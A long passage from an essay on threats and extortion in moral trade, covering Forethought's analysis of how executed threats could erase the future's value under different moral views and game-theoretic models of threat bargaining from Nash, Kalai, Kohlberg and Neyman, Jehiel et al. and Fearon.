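*r* can be high without an extreme moral view, because it combines how much a bad weighs against a good with how much of each a unit of resources can produce. If suffering weighs three times as much as happiness, and a unit of resources can produce three times as much of it, then *r* is 9. In this calculation, a 5% chance that threats will take up 20% of resources is equivalent to a certain loss of 1% to threats, which at *r* = 99 is enough to bring the expected value down to zero.

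The effect of threats also depends on how the other resources are used. The 2-point loss in Forethought's note assumes that everything not used for threats goes to the best possible use. MacAskill does not expect the future to be nearly that good. In *What We Owe the Future* he put its expected value, given that humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be, and he now puts it at 5–10%. Suppose an average unit of resources does 5% as much good as the best use would, and the worst threats are as bad as the best uses are good. Then *r* is 20 even though goods and bads weigh equally, and executed threats erase the value of the future if they take up about 4.8% of resources. If an average unit does 10% as much good, *r* is 10 and the share is about 9.1%.

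MacAskill's estimate averages over many possible futures, so we can't infer the true value of *r* from it. But it does show that someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally is less protected from threats than the first row of the table suggests. If the future would otherwise be worth 5% of the best one, using 1% of resources to carry out worst-case threats would remove about a fifth of its value. MacAskill also says his optimism sets aside risks of vast suffering, which he calls "a big caveat", and executed threats are one source of such suffering.

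Some evidence suggests that the worst experiences are much worse than ordinary ones are good. *No Easy Eutopia* cites a preliminary survey that asked people to compare their most intense experience with their second most intense. More than half said the first was at least twice as intense. This evidence is weak, since it relies on memory and on people's ability to put numbers on their feelings, but it suggests that a threatener who looked for the worst thing to do might find something well outside the normal range. But if Bob would give in to the threat of a milder harm, Alice has no reason to threaten an extreme one, and *r* may be much lower than in the worst case.

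### How the result depends on the moral view

The calculation so far assumes that twice as much of a good thing is always twice as good. But many moral views place an upper limit on how good the future can be, so Moorhouse and MacAskill consider the main types of view separately. They use a scale that sets human extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1. A "best feasible" future is at least as good as the 99.99th percentile of possible outcomes, and a *mostly-great* future is above 0.5.

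For views with an upper limit, it matters a lot when the limit is applied. What Forethought calls joint aggregation subtracts all the bads from all the goods, then applies the limit to the result. Separate aggregation applies a limit to the goods and another function to the bads, then combines them.

Forethought compares an outcome with 10 units of good and 1 of bad with an outcome that has 5 units of good and no bad. To illustrate, suppose that *x* units of good are worth *x*/(1 + *x*), which approaches 1 but never reaches it, and that *x* units of bad are worth −*x*/(1 + *x*). The second outcome is then worth 5/6, or about 0.83, under both joint and separate aggregation. Under joint aggregation, the first outcome has 9 net units and is worth 0.9, so it is better than the second. Under separate aggregation, it is worth 10/11 − 1/2, or about 0.41, so it is much worse.

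The difference between joint and separate aggregation grows with the size of the future. Suppose a civilisation has 1,000 units of resources and loses 1% of them to executed threats, and that goods and bads weigh the same. It then has 990 units of good and 10 of bad. Under joint aggregation, its value is still about 0.999. Under separate aggregation, the goods are again worth about 0.999, but the bads subtract 0.909, which leaves only 0.09.

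The next table gives Moorhouse and MacAskill's judgements of how likely a mostly-great future is if executed threats take up "a small but meaningful fraction" of resources.

| Type of view | Bads do not weigh heavily | Bads weigh heavily |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit, joint aggregation | Likely | Unlikely |
| Upper limit, separate aggregation | Unlikely, with a net value of zero at most | Unlikely, and probably worse than extinction |
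| No upper limit | Uncertain, and unlikely unless the view is unusually compatible with others | Unlikely |

Only one of these cases, the large future under joint aggregation, is reassuring, and a small increase in the weight given to harm can reverse it. With the same 1,000 units, 10 of them used for threats, the net total is 10 and the value is 0.91 if each harmful unit weighs 98 times as much as a good one. At 99 times it is zero, and at 100 times it is negative. The value of a large future stays close to its upper limit until *f* comes near 1/(1 + *r*), and then falls sharply.

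*No Easy Eutopia* treats this sudden drop as a reason to doubt such views. On a joint view, a million galaxies of bads and a million of goods could cancel out, and adding one pleasant solar system would then turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly-great one. Forethought considers joint aggregation with a low upper limit a narrow and rather implausible kind of view. It therefore thinks the view on which small numbers of executed threats do little damage is unlikely to be correct.

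Separate aggregation has the opposite problem, because tiny amounts of bad do great damage. Suppose that a very good society confined to our solar system would be halfway to the upper limit on value, and that bads count symmetrically. Then a civilisation spread across 20 billion galaxies would not be mostly great if it contained a single star system's worth of bads. A threatener would need only a minute share of resources to create that much bad.

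Moorhouse and MacAskill say that if society could prevent value-destroying threats, it would reach a mostly-great future according to every view except the linear ones. That seems too optimistic for separate aggregation, since ordinary cruelty or neglect could also add up to a star system's worth of harm. They could reply that people who cause suffering as a side effect will often stop for a small payment, so trade could remove most of it. But trade might have to remove nearly all of it, and the payments would give some people a reason to cause suffering so that they could be paid to stop.

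Linear views with no upper limit need most of the available resources to go to very specific uses, which the small gains from trade between such views are unlikely to secure. This, rather than threats, is the main obstacle to a mostly great future on these views, but threats can still make the future worse than nothing. Suppose that Bob has a linear view, controls 10% of all resources, and considers what everyone else does with theirs worthless. Without threats, the future is worth 0.1 to him, which is already far from mostly great. If other people's threats do 9 units of harm for each unit of resources they use, the future falls below zero for him once threats take up more than about 1.1% of all resources.

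Since nobody can be sure which view is correct, Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that society should try hard to prevent such threats, even if doing so requires large sacrifices. It is harder to work out how large a sacrifice the threats could justify. *No Easy Eutopia* describes someone who divides their belief equally between three utilitarian views. All three value the best feasible future at 1. Two value the worst feasible future at −1, and the third, which limits how good a future can be but not how bad, values it at −10,000. The average for the worst future is −3,334, so about a 1 in 3,300 chance of it would cancel out the value of an otherwise certain best future.

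This number depends on treating all three views as if they agreed about how much better the best future is than extinction. Forethought calls that choice arbitrary and finds it implausible on reflection. Other ways of comparing the views would give different numbers.

### Whether moral agreement would remove the motive

Threats of this kind rely on moral disagreement, so they might disappear if people came to agree. In the comments on MacAskill's summary at Forethought, one reader asked whether blackmail would still be a problem if there are objective moral truths. The reader suggested that as people became more intelligent, they would get better at judging how confident to be in their moral beliefs. The reply was that blackmail can remain a problem, because many or most people might still not act on the right moral view.

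MacAskill's summary gives several reasons for this. People may reflect too little, or too late for important decisions. They may avoid reflection that threatens their identity or interests. The correct morality might also be so strange that people who understood it would have little desire to follow it. In any case, a threatener does not have to be mistaken about morality. She needs to know what Bob cares about, and a better understanding of ethics could help her find out.

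Partial agreement would still help. Suppose that Alice can spend one unit to cause harm that Bob counts as 99 units. If she doesn't care about animals, her leverage is 99. If she gives their suffering a tenth of the weight that Bob does, she loses 9.9 units morally as well as the one she spends, and her leverage falls to about 9. However little she has to spend to cause the harm, her leverage can't exceed 10. People who share only some of Bob's values can therefore be much less dangerous to him, as long as they give some weight to the victims and don't change their own motives to get rid of that concern.

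Even full agreement about what is good would not always prevent threats. A kidnapper may agree with a child's parents that the child's life is precious and still want the ransom. Agreement removes the motive for threats only if people want to act on it more than they want the resources. A few people who want the resources more could do great damage wherever a small share of resources is enough to cause it.

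### Mutual vulnerability

Bob may be able to threaten Alice in return. If each could do something the other thinks terrible, both would have a reason to hold back.

Deterring threats by threatening to retaliate works best when both parties are about equally exposed, and people with impartial values often aren't in that position. Suppose that Bob has impartial values and Alice cares only about a collection of paintings. She can guard the paintings, and the worst Bob can do is destroy them, while she can create new victims for as long as her resources last. Bob may also be unwilling to retaliate, especially if doing so would harm people or animals. If Moorhouse and MacAskill are right that people with the correct moral view are less inclined to make threats, those people may also be poor at deterring them.

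Deterrence can also make the outcome worse when it fails. Suppose Alice would use 2% of all resources to carry out her threat, and Bob would use another 2% to retaliate. His ability to retaliate then reduces the expected share of resources used this way only if it more than halves the chance that Alice carries out her threat. If that chance starts at 10%, cutting it to 4% lowers the expected share from 0.2% to 0.16%, but cutting it only to 6% raises the share to 0.24%. In either case, Bob also has to use resources to be able to retaliate.

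### The share nobody has estimated

Moorhouse and MacAskill consider threats important but acknowledge that they have "not particularly dug into this issue". They say very little has been written publicly about threats, partly because learning about the subject can make people more likely to threaten others, and researchers are reluctant to spread what they find. Moorhouse answered readers' questions about the series in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, where he explained that the series leaves out negative futures to keep the argument focused. He said that neither he nor MacAskill thinks such futures are very unlikely or not worth attention.

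Their analysis of the different views therefore depends on the assumption that executed threats take up a small but meaningful share of resources. They do not estimate that share or the harm done per unit. The premises about moral difference and leverage are plausible, but they show only that threats could be attractive to make, not how often anyone would carry one out.

One reason to expect the share to be small is that carrying out a threat uses Alice's resources without getting her what Bob has already refused to give, so she would like to do it rarely and use as little as possible. Whether this keeps the loss small depends on *r*. Suppose that carrying out every threat would take 2% of all resources, and that the threats actually carried out account for one-twentieth of that, so that *f* is 0.1%. On a linear view, the future loses 1% of its value if *r* is 9, 10% if *r* is 99, and all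 of it if *r* is 999.

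## How threats change the terms of an agreement

A threat can leave Bob much worse off even if Alice never carries it out, because it changes the disagreement point. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), Nash worked out which threats two parties would choose and what agreement they would then reach.

### Choosing the disagreement point

Nash considered two people whose interests are "neither completely opposed nor completely coincident" and who can make enforceable agreements. An early version of his paper, which the RAND Corporation published in 1950, describes two ways to derive the solution, one from general properties that a solution should have and the other from a model of how the parties negotiate.

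*Cooperative strategic games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2021) describes a two-stage negotiation between parties who can pay each other. First, each party commits to a plan for what it will do if the talks fail. The two plans together fix the disagreement point. The parties then apply the Nash bargaining solution to that point. Economists call this *variable-threat bargaining* because the parties choose what happens if they disagree instead of taking it as given.

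Nash counted as a threat any plan for what a party will do if there is no agreement, even if the plan harms nobody. If Alice plans to go on living as she did before she met Bob, that is a "threat" in his model, though it is not one by the never-met baseline. The calculation depends only on what the plans would leave each party with.

Suppose the parties can transfer payoffs one for one, as Alice and Bob can with their units. Let S be the largest total they can reach together, and let d₁ and d₂ be what their threats would leave them with. Each party then receives its disagreement payoff plus half of the surplus from agreeing. For the first party this is

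d₁ + (S − d₁ − d₂)/2 = (S + d₁ − d₂)/2,

and the second party receives (S − d₁ + d₂)/2.

The threats do not affect S, because nobody carries them out if there is an agreement. The first party therefore wants d₁ − d₂ to be as large as possible, and the second wants it to be as small as possible. Even if the parties agree about many things, choosing threats is a *zero-sum game*, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss.

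The mathematician John von Neumann proved that every two-person zero-sum game with a finite number of strategies has a *value*, which is the average payoff that the first party can guarantee itself and the second can stop it from exceeding. If D is the value of the game played over the difference in payoffs, the agreement gives the first party (S + D)/2 and the second (S − D)/2.

The agreement depends only on the difference between the parties' disagreement payoffs, so payoffs of 5 each lead to the same agreement as −50 each. A party can therefore gain from a threat that would hurt itself, as long as it would hurt the other party more. If carrying out a threat would lower Alice's payoff by *c* and Bob's by *h*, making the threat shifts the difference in her favor by *h* − *c*, and she gains half of that amount in the agreement. She thus benefits from any threat with leverage (*h*/*c*) above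 1.

### Alice's threat and Bob's reply

Alice and Bob have 5 units each and can reach a total of 12 by cooperating. If neither threatens the other, D, Alice's payoff without a deal minus Bob's, is 0 and each gets 6. If Alice instead commits to spending 1 unit on mistreating animals should Bob refuse her terms, and Bob counts the harm as a loss of 9 units, then without a deal she would have 4 and he would have −4, so D is 8. The agreement then gives Alice (12 + 8)/2 = 10 and Bob (12 − 8)/2 = 2.

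Bob would have had 5 if he had never met her. He accepts 2 because he would now get −4 if they failed to agree. Both gain 6 relative to the disagreement point, so by Nash's rule they have split the surplus equally.

If the surplus comes from 2 units spent on something they both value, Bob gets only those 2 units, and Alice decides how to use the other 8. A bigger threat would get her nothing more. If she committed 2 units to cruelty, the formula would give her 14 and Bob −2, but he would have nothing left to hand over. A smaller threat would get her less. Half a unit of cruelty would leave her with 4.5 and Bob with 0.5, so D would be 4 and they would agree on 8 for her and 4 for him.

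Bob can improve his terms by planning a defence. Suppose he could spend 1 unit to cut the harm from 9 to 3. If the talks failed, he would then have 1 and Alice would have 4, so D falls to 3 and the agreement gives her 7.5 and him 4.5. He never has to build the defence, as long as he has committed to building it if there is no deal.

Bob could also threaten Alice. Suppose that he too can spend 1 unit to do harm that she counts as 9. The table shows what each would have without a deal.

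| | Bob does not threaten | Bob threatens |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice does not threaten** | 5 and 5 (difference 0) | −4 and 4 (difference −8) |
| **Alice threatens** | 4 and −4 (difference 8) | −5 and −5 (difference 0) |

Whatever Bob does, Alice can shift the difference by 8 in her favor by making the threat, and the same is true of him, so both make it. The difference is then 0 and each gets 6, just as if neither could threaten. But if the talks failed, each would now have −5 instead of 5. A 1 in 11 chance of failure would cancel out what each expects to gain over isolation.

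In this model, threats change who gets what, though nobody carries them out. Alice's threat moves 4 units from Bob to her, and the total stays at 12 because the means of making threats are free. If a party instead had to spend 3 units before it could make a threat, and only Alice did so, she would end with 7 and Bob with 2. Bob would then do better to spend 3 units as well, which would leave each of them with 3. That is less than the 5 each would have had in isolation, even though they reach an agreement and no animal comes to harm.

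### What the parties have to know and be able to do

*The Bargaining Problem* assumes two highly rational people with equal bargaining skill who fully know each other's preferences. Alice therefore knows that Bob counts her cruelty as a loss of 9. If he could convince her that he counts it as a loss of only 2, she would expect a difference of 1 and settle for 6.5, leaving him with 5.5 instead of 2.

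The threats also have to be binding. Kohlberg and Neyman give an example in which the first party can choose "up" or "down". If it chooses down, both get nothing. If it chooses up, the second party decides whether the payoffs are 1 and 5 or 2 and 4. Without commitments or side payments, the first party chooses up, since down would only hurt it, and the second party takes 5. In Nash's model, the first party commits to down if there is no agreement. The difference between their payoffs without an agreement is then 0, so they split the total of 6 equally. The first party gets 3 instead of 1 because it committed to an action it would never want to take.

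In Nash's model, the parties can commit to a plan for what happens if the talks fail, but they cannot commit to rejecting certain terms. Bob, for example, cannot rule out in advance every deal that leaves him with less than 5. Games with more freedom to commit can have many equilibria, which are outcomes where neither party would gain by changing its strategy alone. In such games, other divisions may be just as stable as the one the formula picks out.

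Nash's own two-stage game has a similar difficulty. If each party demands a share and the shares add up to the total, neither gains by asking for more or less, so many divisions are possible. Nash suggested a way to choose among them but did not pursue it. *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) turns his suggestion into a formal argument and applies similar reasoning to a game with no fixed end. This gives a firmer basis for expecting Nash's division if the parties agree, but it does not show whether real opponents will agree.

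### When payments lose value on the way

The formula also relies on each payment being worth as much to the recipient as to the payer, which economists call *transferable utility*. But Bob might own land that is worth more to his cause than to Alice's, or he might only be able to pay her in favours that help her less than they burden him.

Suppose Alice and Bob can still reach 6 each, but each unit that one of them gives up from there adds only half a unit to the other's payoff. Alice makes the same threat as before, so the disagreement point is 4 for Alice and −4 for Bob. If Bob accepts a payoff of *b*, below 6, Alice gets 9 − *b*/2. The product of their gains over the disagreement point is (5 − *b*/2)(*b* + 4), which is largest when *b* is 3. Bob ends with 3 and Alice with 7.5.

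Bob keeps more than he did when payments lost nothing, because buying Alice off is now less efficient. But together they have 10.5 units instead of 12. The payment forced by the threat destroyed the other 1.5, even though nobody carried the threat out.

Such losses also make weak threats useless. In this example, if carrying out a threat would leave Alice 1 unit worse off, Bob pays her nothing unless it would do more than 3 units of harm. Otherwise they stay at 6 each. If payments were lossless, she would gain from any threat that would do more than 1 unit of harm.

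Economists also disagree about the right solution when utility is not transferable. Kalai and Kalai (2013), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, show that the main theories of variable threats, including those of Nash, Howard Raiffa and Reinhard Selten, all give the same answer for two parties with full information and transferable utility. This agreement is some reason to trust the formula in that setting. In other settings, the theories can give different answers because they rest on different ideas of a reasonable settlement. For example, Nash's rule maximises the product of the parties' gains, while an egalitarian rule equalises them.

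### The cooperative-competitive value

Kalai and Kalai call their common answer the cooperative-competitive value, or *coco value*. To find it, they split a game in two. If an outcome gives the parties payoffs *a* and *b*, then

(*a*, *b*) = ((*a* + *b*)/2, (*a* + *b*)/2) + ((*a* − *b*)/2, (*b* − *a*)/2).

The coco value splits the game into two parts. In the first, both parties receive the same amount, so both want the highest total, S. In the second, one party gains what the other loses. Each party's coco value is its half of the highest total, S/2, plus its value in the zero-sum game, which is D/2 for one party and −D/2 for the other. The parties therefore receive (S + D)/2 and (S − D)/2.

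Kalai and Kalai (2011) illustrate this with two hot-dog vendors. Each can sell at an airport, where customers want 40 hot dogs a day, or at a beach, where they want 100. The first vendor makes $1 on each hot dog and the second makes $2. If they choose the same place, they share its customers equally. They earn the most together, $240, if the first vendor goes to the airport and the second to the beach. An equal split would give each $120. In the zero-sum game, both go to the beach, where the second vendor earns $50 more than the first, so half of that difference, $25, moves from the first vendor's share to the second's. The coco value is therefore $95 for the first vendor and $145 for the second. Since the first earns only $40 at the airport, the second pays it $55 a day to have the beach to itself.

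The "threat" here is ordinary competition, since each vendor would go to the beach anyway without a deal. The formula treats this plan the same way as Alice's plan to mistreat animals. It also applies to moral trade without threats. In another of Kalai and Kalai's examples, one person can make a sacrifice that costs him $1 and is worth $3 to someone else. Under the coco value, he makes the sacrifice in return for $2, so each gains $1. Paul could give up meat for Victoria on similar terms.

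Kalai and Kalai derive the coco value from a list of axioms, one of which is that taking an action away from a party can never raise its payoff. So a party never benefits from having scruples. If Bob could threaten Alice in return but refuses on principle, he gets 2 instead of 6. The same axiom implies that a party never loses by acquiring a new way to hurt others, provided acquiring it takes no resources.

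Kalai and Kalai also extend the coco value to parties with private information. Suppose the beach has 200 customers when it is sunny and none when it is cloudy, and sun and cloud are equally likely. If neither vendor knows the weather, average demand is still 100 and the split is still $95 and $145. If the first vendor knows the weather in advance, the total rises to $260 and that vendor gets the extra $20.

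But this extension covers only information that the parties can check after the fact, such as the weather. It excludes information that may stay private forever, such as how much someone enjoys owning a work of art. How much Bob minds cruelty to animals may also stay private, so the extension does not help Alice and Bob with the information that most affects how large a concession a threat can win.

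### Threats among several parties

With three or more parties, a theory also has to account for the groups they might form. Von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern assigned each group the total payoff it could guarantee whatever everyone else did. Lloyd Shapley then calculated each party's payoff as an average of what it adds to the groups it could join. Shapley noticed that the guaranteed totals don't show whether a threat hurts only its target or both sides.

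Shapley's method goes wrong in the case of Alice and Bob. Alice can guarantee herself 5 by not being cruel, or hold Bob down to −4 by being cruel. She cannot do both at once, but Shapley's method uses both numbers and gives her 10.5. It would still give her 10.5 if she lost 3 units instead of 1 by being cruel. With Nash's method, the larger loss reduces D from 8 to 6 and Alice's payoff from 10 to 9.

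In 1963 John Harsanyi carried Nash's approach over to larger groups by looking at differences. For each group, he took the most by which its members could guarantee that their total would exceed everyone else's. Roger Myerson's *Threat Equilibria and Fair Settlements in Cooperative Games*, from 1978, also had every possible group choose a joint threat. Kohlberg and Neyman (2018), in *Games of Threats*, studied the mathematical structure behind this. In a *game of threats*, each group S of the parties N has a threat power d(S), and

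d(S) = −d(N∖S),

where N∖S is everyone outside the group. If one side can guarantee a lead of 8, the other side can guarantee no better than to be 8 behind.

Conditions like Shapley's provably single out one way to divide the payoffs. To find what a party receives, one averages the threat powers of all groups of a given size that include it, then averages the results over all sizes. For two parties, this gives Nash's solution.

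Suppose that Alice, Bob and Carol each have 5 units and no gains from cooperation. Alice can spend 1 unit on cruelty that Bob and Carol each count as 9 units of harm. If she acts alone against both of them, she has 4 units and they have a total of −8, so her threat power is 4 − (−8) = 12. If Alice and Bob act together against Carol, cruelty doesn't help them because it hurts Bob as much as Carol. Their threat power is 10 − 5 = 5, as it is for Alice and Carol against Bob. All three together have 15. Alice's payoff is (12 + 5 + 15)/3, or about 10.7, so she extorts about 5.7 units, or 2.8 from each of the others. If Bob were her only target and they had no other gains to share, she would extort 4.

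As the number of targets grows, each gives up less, but Alice collects more in total. With 1,000 targets, she would collect about 2,250 units, or 2.25 from each, and carrying out the cruelty would still take only 1 unit of her own. This example quantifies the danger of sharing an impartial concern with many other people.

Each target here gives up about a quarter of what it would lose if the threat were carried out. Kohlberg and Neyman find the same fraction for a regulator who can approve or reject every building project in an area, and who takes about a quarter of the projects' combined value in bribes. If two regulators both have to approve, together they take about 42%. If approval from either one is enough, they take only about 8%. Threateners who can each do the harm alone are like regulators who must all approve, since the target avoids the harm only if every threatener holds back.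 As the number of threateners grows, their combined share approaches everything the target would lose.

These numbers are based on the assumption that everybody reaches a single agreement that wastes nothing. That is a strong assumption with a thousand targets, since each can hope that the others will pay. Kohlberg and Neyman acknowledge that it does not hold in some models of bargaining.

### Collecting from those who fear a sale

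A threatener who can commit to the right rules may be able to stop each target from waiting for another to pay. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) shows how a seller can do this, with Ukraine as its main example. When the Soviet Union broke up, 176 intercontinental missiles were on Ukrainian soil. The United States and Russia had no use for the missiles but feared that other countries would get them. Ukraine agreed to give up nuclear weapons, and in 1994 the United States gave it $350 million in economic aid, $350 million towards dismantling the weapons and a further $200 million. Russia is thought to have cancelled around $900 million of Ukraine's debts.

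In one model, a seller has one object, and each possible buyer cares about who gets it. Suppose that country X would pay 10 for a weapon, and that a sale to X would do 30 units of harm to country Y and 20 to country Z. Neither Y nor Z wants the weapon for itself. The seller can announce that she will keep the weapon if Y pays just under 30 and Z pays just under 20, and that X will get it if either refuses. She then collects almost 50 without selling the weapon, compared with 10 from an ordinary sale to X.

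Z might have hoped that Y's payment alone would keep the weapon off the market. The seller rules this out by making the sale depend on each payment separately. Jehiel and colleagues add rules for cases where several buyers refuse, so that taking part is each buyer's best choice whatever the others do.

The seller must be able to bind herself to these rules. If Y refused, Z would still pay almost 20 to prevent the sale, more than the 10 X offers. The seller would then rather take Z's money and keep the weapon, and if Y expected her to do that, it would not pay. By Schelling's definition, her announcement to Y is a threat. If she could not bind herself and would simply sell to the highest bidder, it would be a warning. Under the never-met baseline, Ukraine, which inherited its missiles, would also come off better than a country that built weapons in order to be paid not to sell them.

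Jehiel and colleagues claim only that the best procedure for selling shares some features with what Ukraine did. Part of the American money was for dismantling the missiles, which costs money whether or not anyone makes a threat, so the payments do not show that Ukraine was extorting money.

As in Nash's model, the outcome with full information is efficient. The seller keeps the weapon whenever the total harm of a sale is greater than the weapon's value to the buyer. If the harm to Y and Z were only 3 and 2, she would sell to X for 10. Countries that do not get the weapon may have to pay even when it is sold, if the seller could have sold it to someone they fear more.

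The buyers would all do better if they jointly refused to take part, but if they cannot pay one another, any such pact breaks down, because once the others have refused, X can get the weapon for slightly less than its value to X. With side payments, Y and Z could instead pay X a little over 10 to stay away, far less than the 50 they would otherwise pay the seller. However, if the seller anticipates a particular pact, she can design rules that give some of its members a reason to break it. Jehiel and colleagues also find it hard to imagine the United States credibly agreeing to pay possible buyers in the Middle East not to buy.

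The outcome can be worse when only the buyers know how much they value the weapon and how much harm they would do with it. The seller can still collect payments from countries that fear a sale. But the harm a buyer would do to others does not affect what it is willing to pay, so she cannot make the sale depend on how much harm each buyer would actually do. If that harm is unrelated to how much buyers value the weapon, she has to rely on the average harm. She may then sell to an unusually dangerous buyer, even though the harm to others exceeds the weapon's value to that buyer.

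## Why threats are sometimes carried out

In Nash's model the parties always agree, so nobody has to carry out a threat. Carrying one out leaves both sides worse off than a deal would. If Bob refuses to pay and Alice mistreats the animals, she ends with 4 and he with −4, whereas even the deal that favoured her most would have given her 10 and him 2. If both could foresee this, they should have settled first.

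Political scientists have the same puzzle about war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, imagines two states dividing $100. If they go to war, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split between $31–$69 and $69–$31. More generally, if state A would win with probability *p* and fighting costs the two states *c*_A and *c*_B, both prefer to give A any share between *p* − *c*_A and *p* + *c*_B. Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, compares this puzzle with an older one about strikes. Tomasik raises it about animals, since two evenly matched bull seals could split a harem of 100 cows and avoid injury.

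To solve the puzzle, one has to explain why the parties missed a deal that both preferred, as well as why fighting or making a threat was worth the risk. Fearon puts more weight on private information, and on promises that a party would later want to break, than on issues that can't be divided, for which he mentions abortion as a possible example. He doubts that indivisibility explains much, because side payments, lotteries and links to other issues can usually create a middle position.

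### What the parties hide from each other

If both of Fearon's states were sure of winning, each would expect $80 from war and no split would satisfy both. But rational parties with the same information should agree about the odds, so if they disagree, one must know something the other does not. In a moral threat, Alice most needs to know how much Bob minds.

Suppose she can make one final demand, and knows only that Bob counts the harm from her cruelty as either 9 units or 1. If he refuses, he will have −4 in the first case and 4 in the second. He would accept a deal that left him slightly more than 4 in either case, and she would get almost 8. If she demands 10, he pays only if he counts the harm as 9. Otherwise he refuses and she ends with 4. If *s* is the chance that he minds a lot, the larger demand is better for her when

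10*s* + 4(1 − *s*) > 8,

which means that *s* is above 2/3. If she puts it at 75%, she expects 8.5 from the larger demand, and a one in four chance of having to carry out her threat. Fearon shows that this trade-off appears under broad conditions: a party that does not know the other's resolve will often ask for enough to run some risk of conflict.

Bob could tell Alice how much he minds, but she would have no reason to believe him. If he minded a lot, he would still say that he hardly minded, in the hope of better terms. In Fearon's model, when a party loses nothing by making an announcement, the other side makes the same demand whatever it hears. To be believed, Bob would have to do something he would find too painful if he minded a lot. For instance, he could let Alice mistreat a few animals and still not pay. That might convince her, but she would have carried out a small threat.

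Bob also has to judge whether Alice is bluffing. Giving in leaves him with 2. Suppose that refusing leaves him with −4 if the threat is real, and that they settle at 6 each if it is a bluff. If *b* is the chance that the threat is real, he does better on average by refusing when 6(1 − *b*) − 4*b* is more than 2, which means *b* is below 40%. Alice's threat may therefore fail even though she is fully committed to it, because Bob thinks the chance that it is real is only 30%.

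Fearon finds a similar misjudgement in July 1914. The Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". German leaders knew that Russia had a reason to sound determined whether or not it was.

A better bargaining procedure can't always prevent such failures. In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite studied a buyer and a seller who each know privately what a good is worth to them, and who can't be sure that a sale would benefit both. They proved that no voluntary procedure can guarantee a trade whenever both could gain, unless money comes from outside. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) treats this result as a classic case of rational bargainers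 failing to cooperate. The result applies readily to moral trade. If Paul would give up meat for as little as $300 and Victoria would pay up to $400, he may hold out for $450 or she may offer only $200, and they lose a deal that would have benefited both.

The theorem explains less about Alice's threat. Alice could have spared the animals with a deal that Bob would have accepted however much he minded, but she passed it up because she expected to do better by asking for more.

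Even if we knew everything each side knew, we could not predict which threats would fail. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether a given dispute ends in war is partly a matter of chance. Four threateners with Alice's beliefs would all demand 10, and on average one of them would face a target who refused.

### How much failure a threatener can afford

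Now suppose that Alice has only two options, to threaten Bob with her demand of 10 or to accept the fair deal of 6. She gains 4 if he yields and loses 2 if she has to carry out the threat. If he yields with probability *q*, threatening pays when

10*q* + 4(1 − *q*) > 6,

or when *q* is above 1/3. She can therefore rationally accept failure up to two times in three. At that rate Bob would average −2, since he would have 2 a third of the time and −4 the rest of the time. His losses have no place in her calculation.

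If Alice loses less by inflicting the same harm on Bob, she can accept her threat failing more often. In the table, she asks Bob for 4 units more than the fair deal gives her. The last column shows the case with no gains from trade, so the fair deal is for each to keep 5 units.

| Cost to Alice of carrying out the threat | Chance of yielding she needs, with gains from trade | Chance she needs, without them |
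|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 33% | 20% |
| 0.5 units | 27% | 11% |
| 0.1 units | 22% | 2% |

When there are gains from trade, she needs at least a 20% chance of success for a threat to be worthwhile, even if cruelty takes nothing from her, because a failed threat loses her the unit she would have gained by cooperating. Parties with little to offer each other lack this restraint, so they may be the most willing to make threats that will probably fail.

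When both make threats, each gets 6 if they agree and −5 if they don't. Let *p* be the chance of failure. Bargaining is as good as isolation when

6(1 − *p*) − 5*p* = 5,

which gives *p* = 1/11, or about 9%. If failure is more likely than that, both would do better never to have met. Worse threats leave less room for error. If each counted the other's cruelty as 99 units of harm instead of 9, a chance of failure above 1 in 101 would be too much.

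When the chance of failing to agree is between 1/11 and 4/5, Alice and Bob each choose to threaten, even though both end up worse off on average than in isolation. Neither has a reason to stop alone. If Bob threatens and Alice does not, she gets 2 if they agree and −4 if they fail. If she threatens too, she gets 6 or −5. Assuming her threat doesn't change the chance of failure, she prefers to threaten unless that chance is above 4/5. The same limit applies if Bob makes no threat.

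### Commitments that collide

Parties can also fail to agree even when they know everything about each other's values, because each may bind itself to a demand before learning that the other has done the same. Schelling saw bargaining as a struggle to convince the other side that one is committed, and Vincent Crawford formalized this idea in 1982. *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei 2025) explains a 2008 result by Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen that shows why the demands can be so extreme.

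Suppose two parties are dividing a surplus of 1. Each can stay flexible or pay a small fee to commit to a demand. If both are flexible, they get half each. If only one commits, it gets what it demanded and the other takes the rest. If both commit to demands that add up to more than 1, they lose the surplus.

Committing to half or less is pointless, because a flexible party would do at least as well without paying the fee. Each party can therefore expect the other to commit only to more than half. A demand above half is incompatible with such a commitment, so it succeeds only if the other party is flexible, and in that case a party might as well demand everything. Compare a party that always commits to 0.7 with one that commits to the whole surplus 70% of the time and otherwise stays flexible. Against a flexible opponent, the first party gets 0.7, while the second averages 0.7 from its commitments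 and another 0.15 from staying flexible. The second party also pays the fee less often and does no worse against an opponent who has committed, so a moderate demand is never the best choice.

One party may take everything while the other gives way, or both may choose at random between committing to demand everything and staying flexible. In the second case, if the fee for committing is 0.05, each has to commit 90% of the time to keep the other indifferent between the two choices, so they collide 81% of the time. If the fee falls to 0.01, they collide 96% of the time. A lower fee leads to more conflict here because a smaller chance of success is enough to make committing worthwhile.

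*Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* cites another of Ellingsen and Miettinen's findings, that if bargainers can try to commit only before they negotiate, and their attempts can fail, both may inevitably try to commit to incompatible terms. If each attempt independently succeeds 60% of the time, both bargainers end up committed to incompatible terms 36% of the time.

When two demands are incompatible in these models, the parties lose only the surplus. Alice and Bob would each go back to 5, with no harm to the animals. The outcome is much worse if Alice has committed to cruelty unless she gets 10, while Bob has committed never to give in to threats. Either commitment would have worked if the other party had been flexible, but with both in place, Alice ends up with 4 and Bob with −4.

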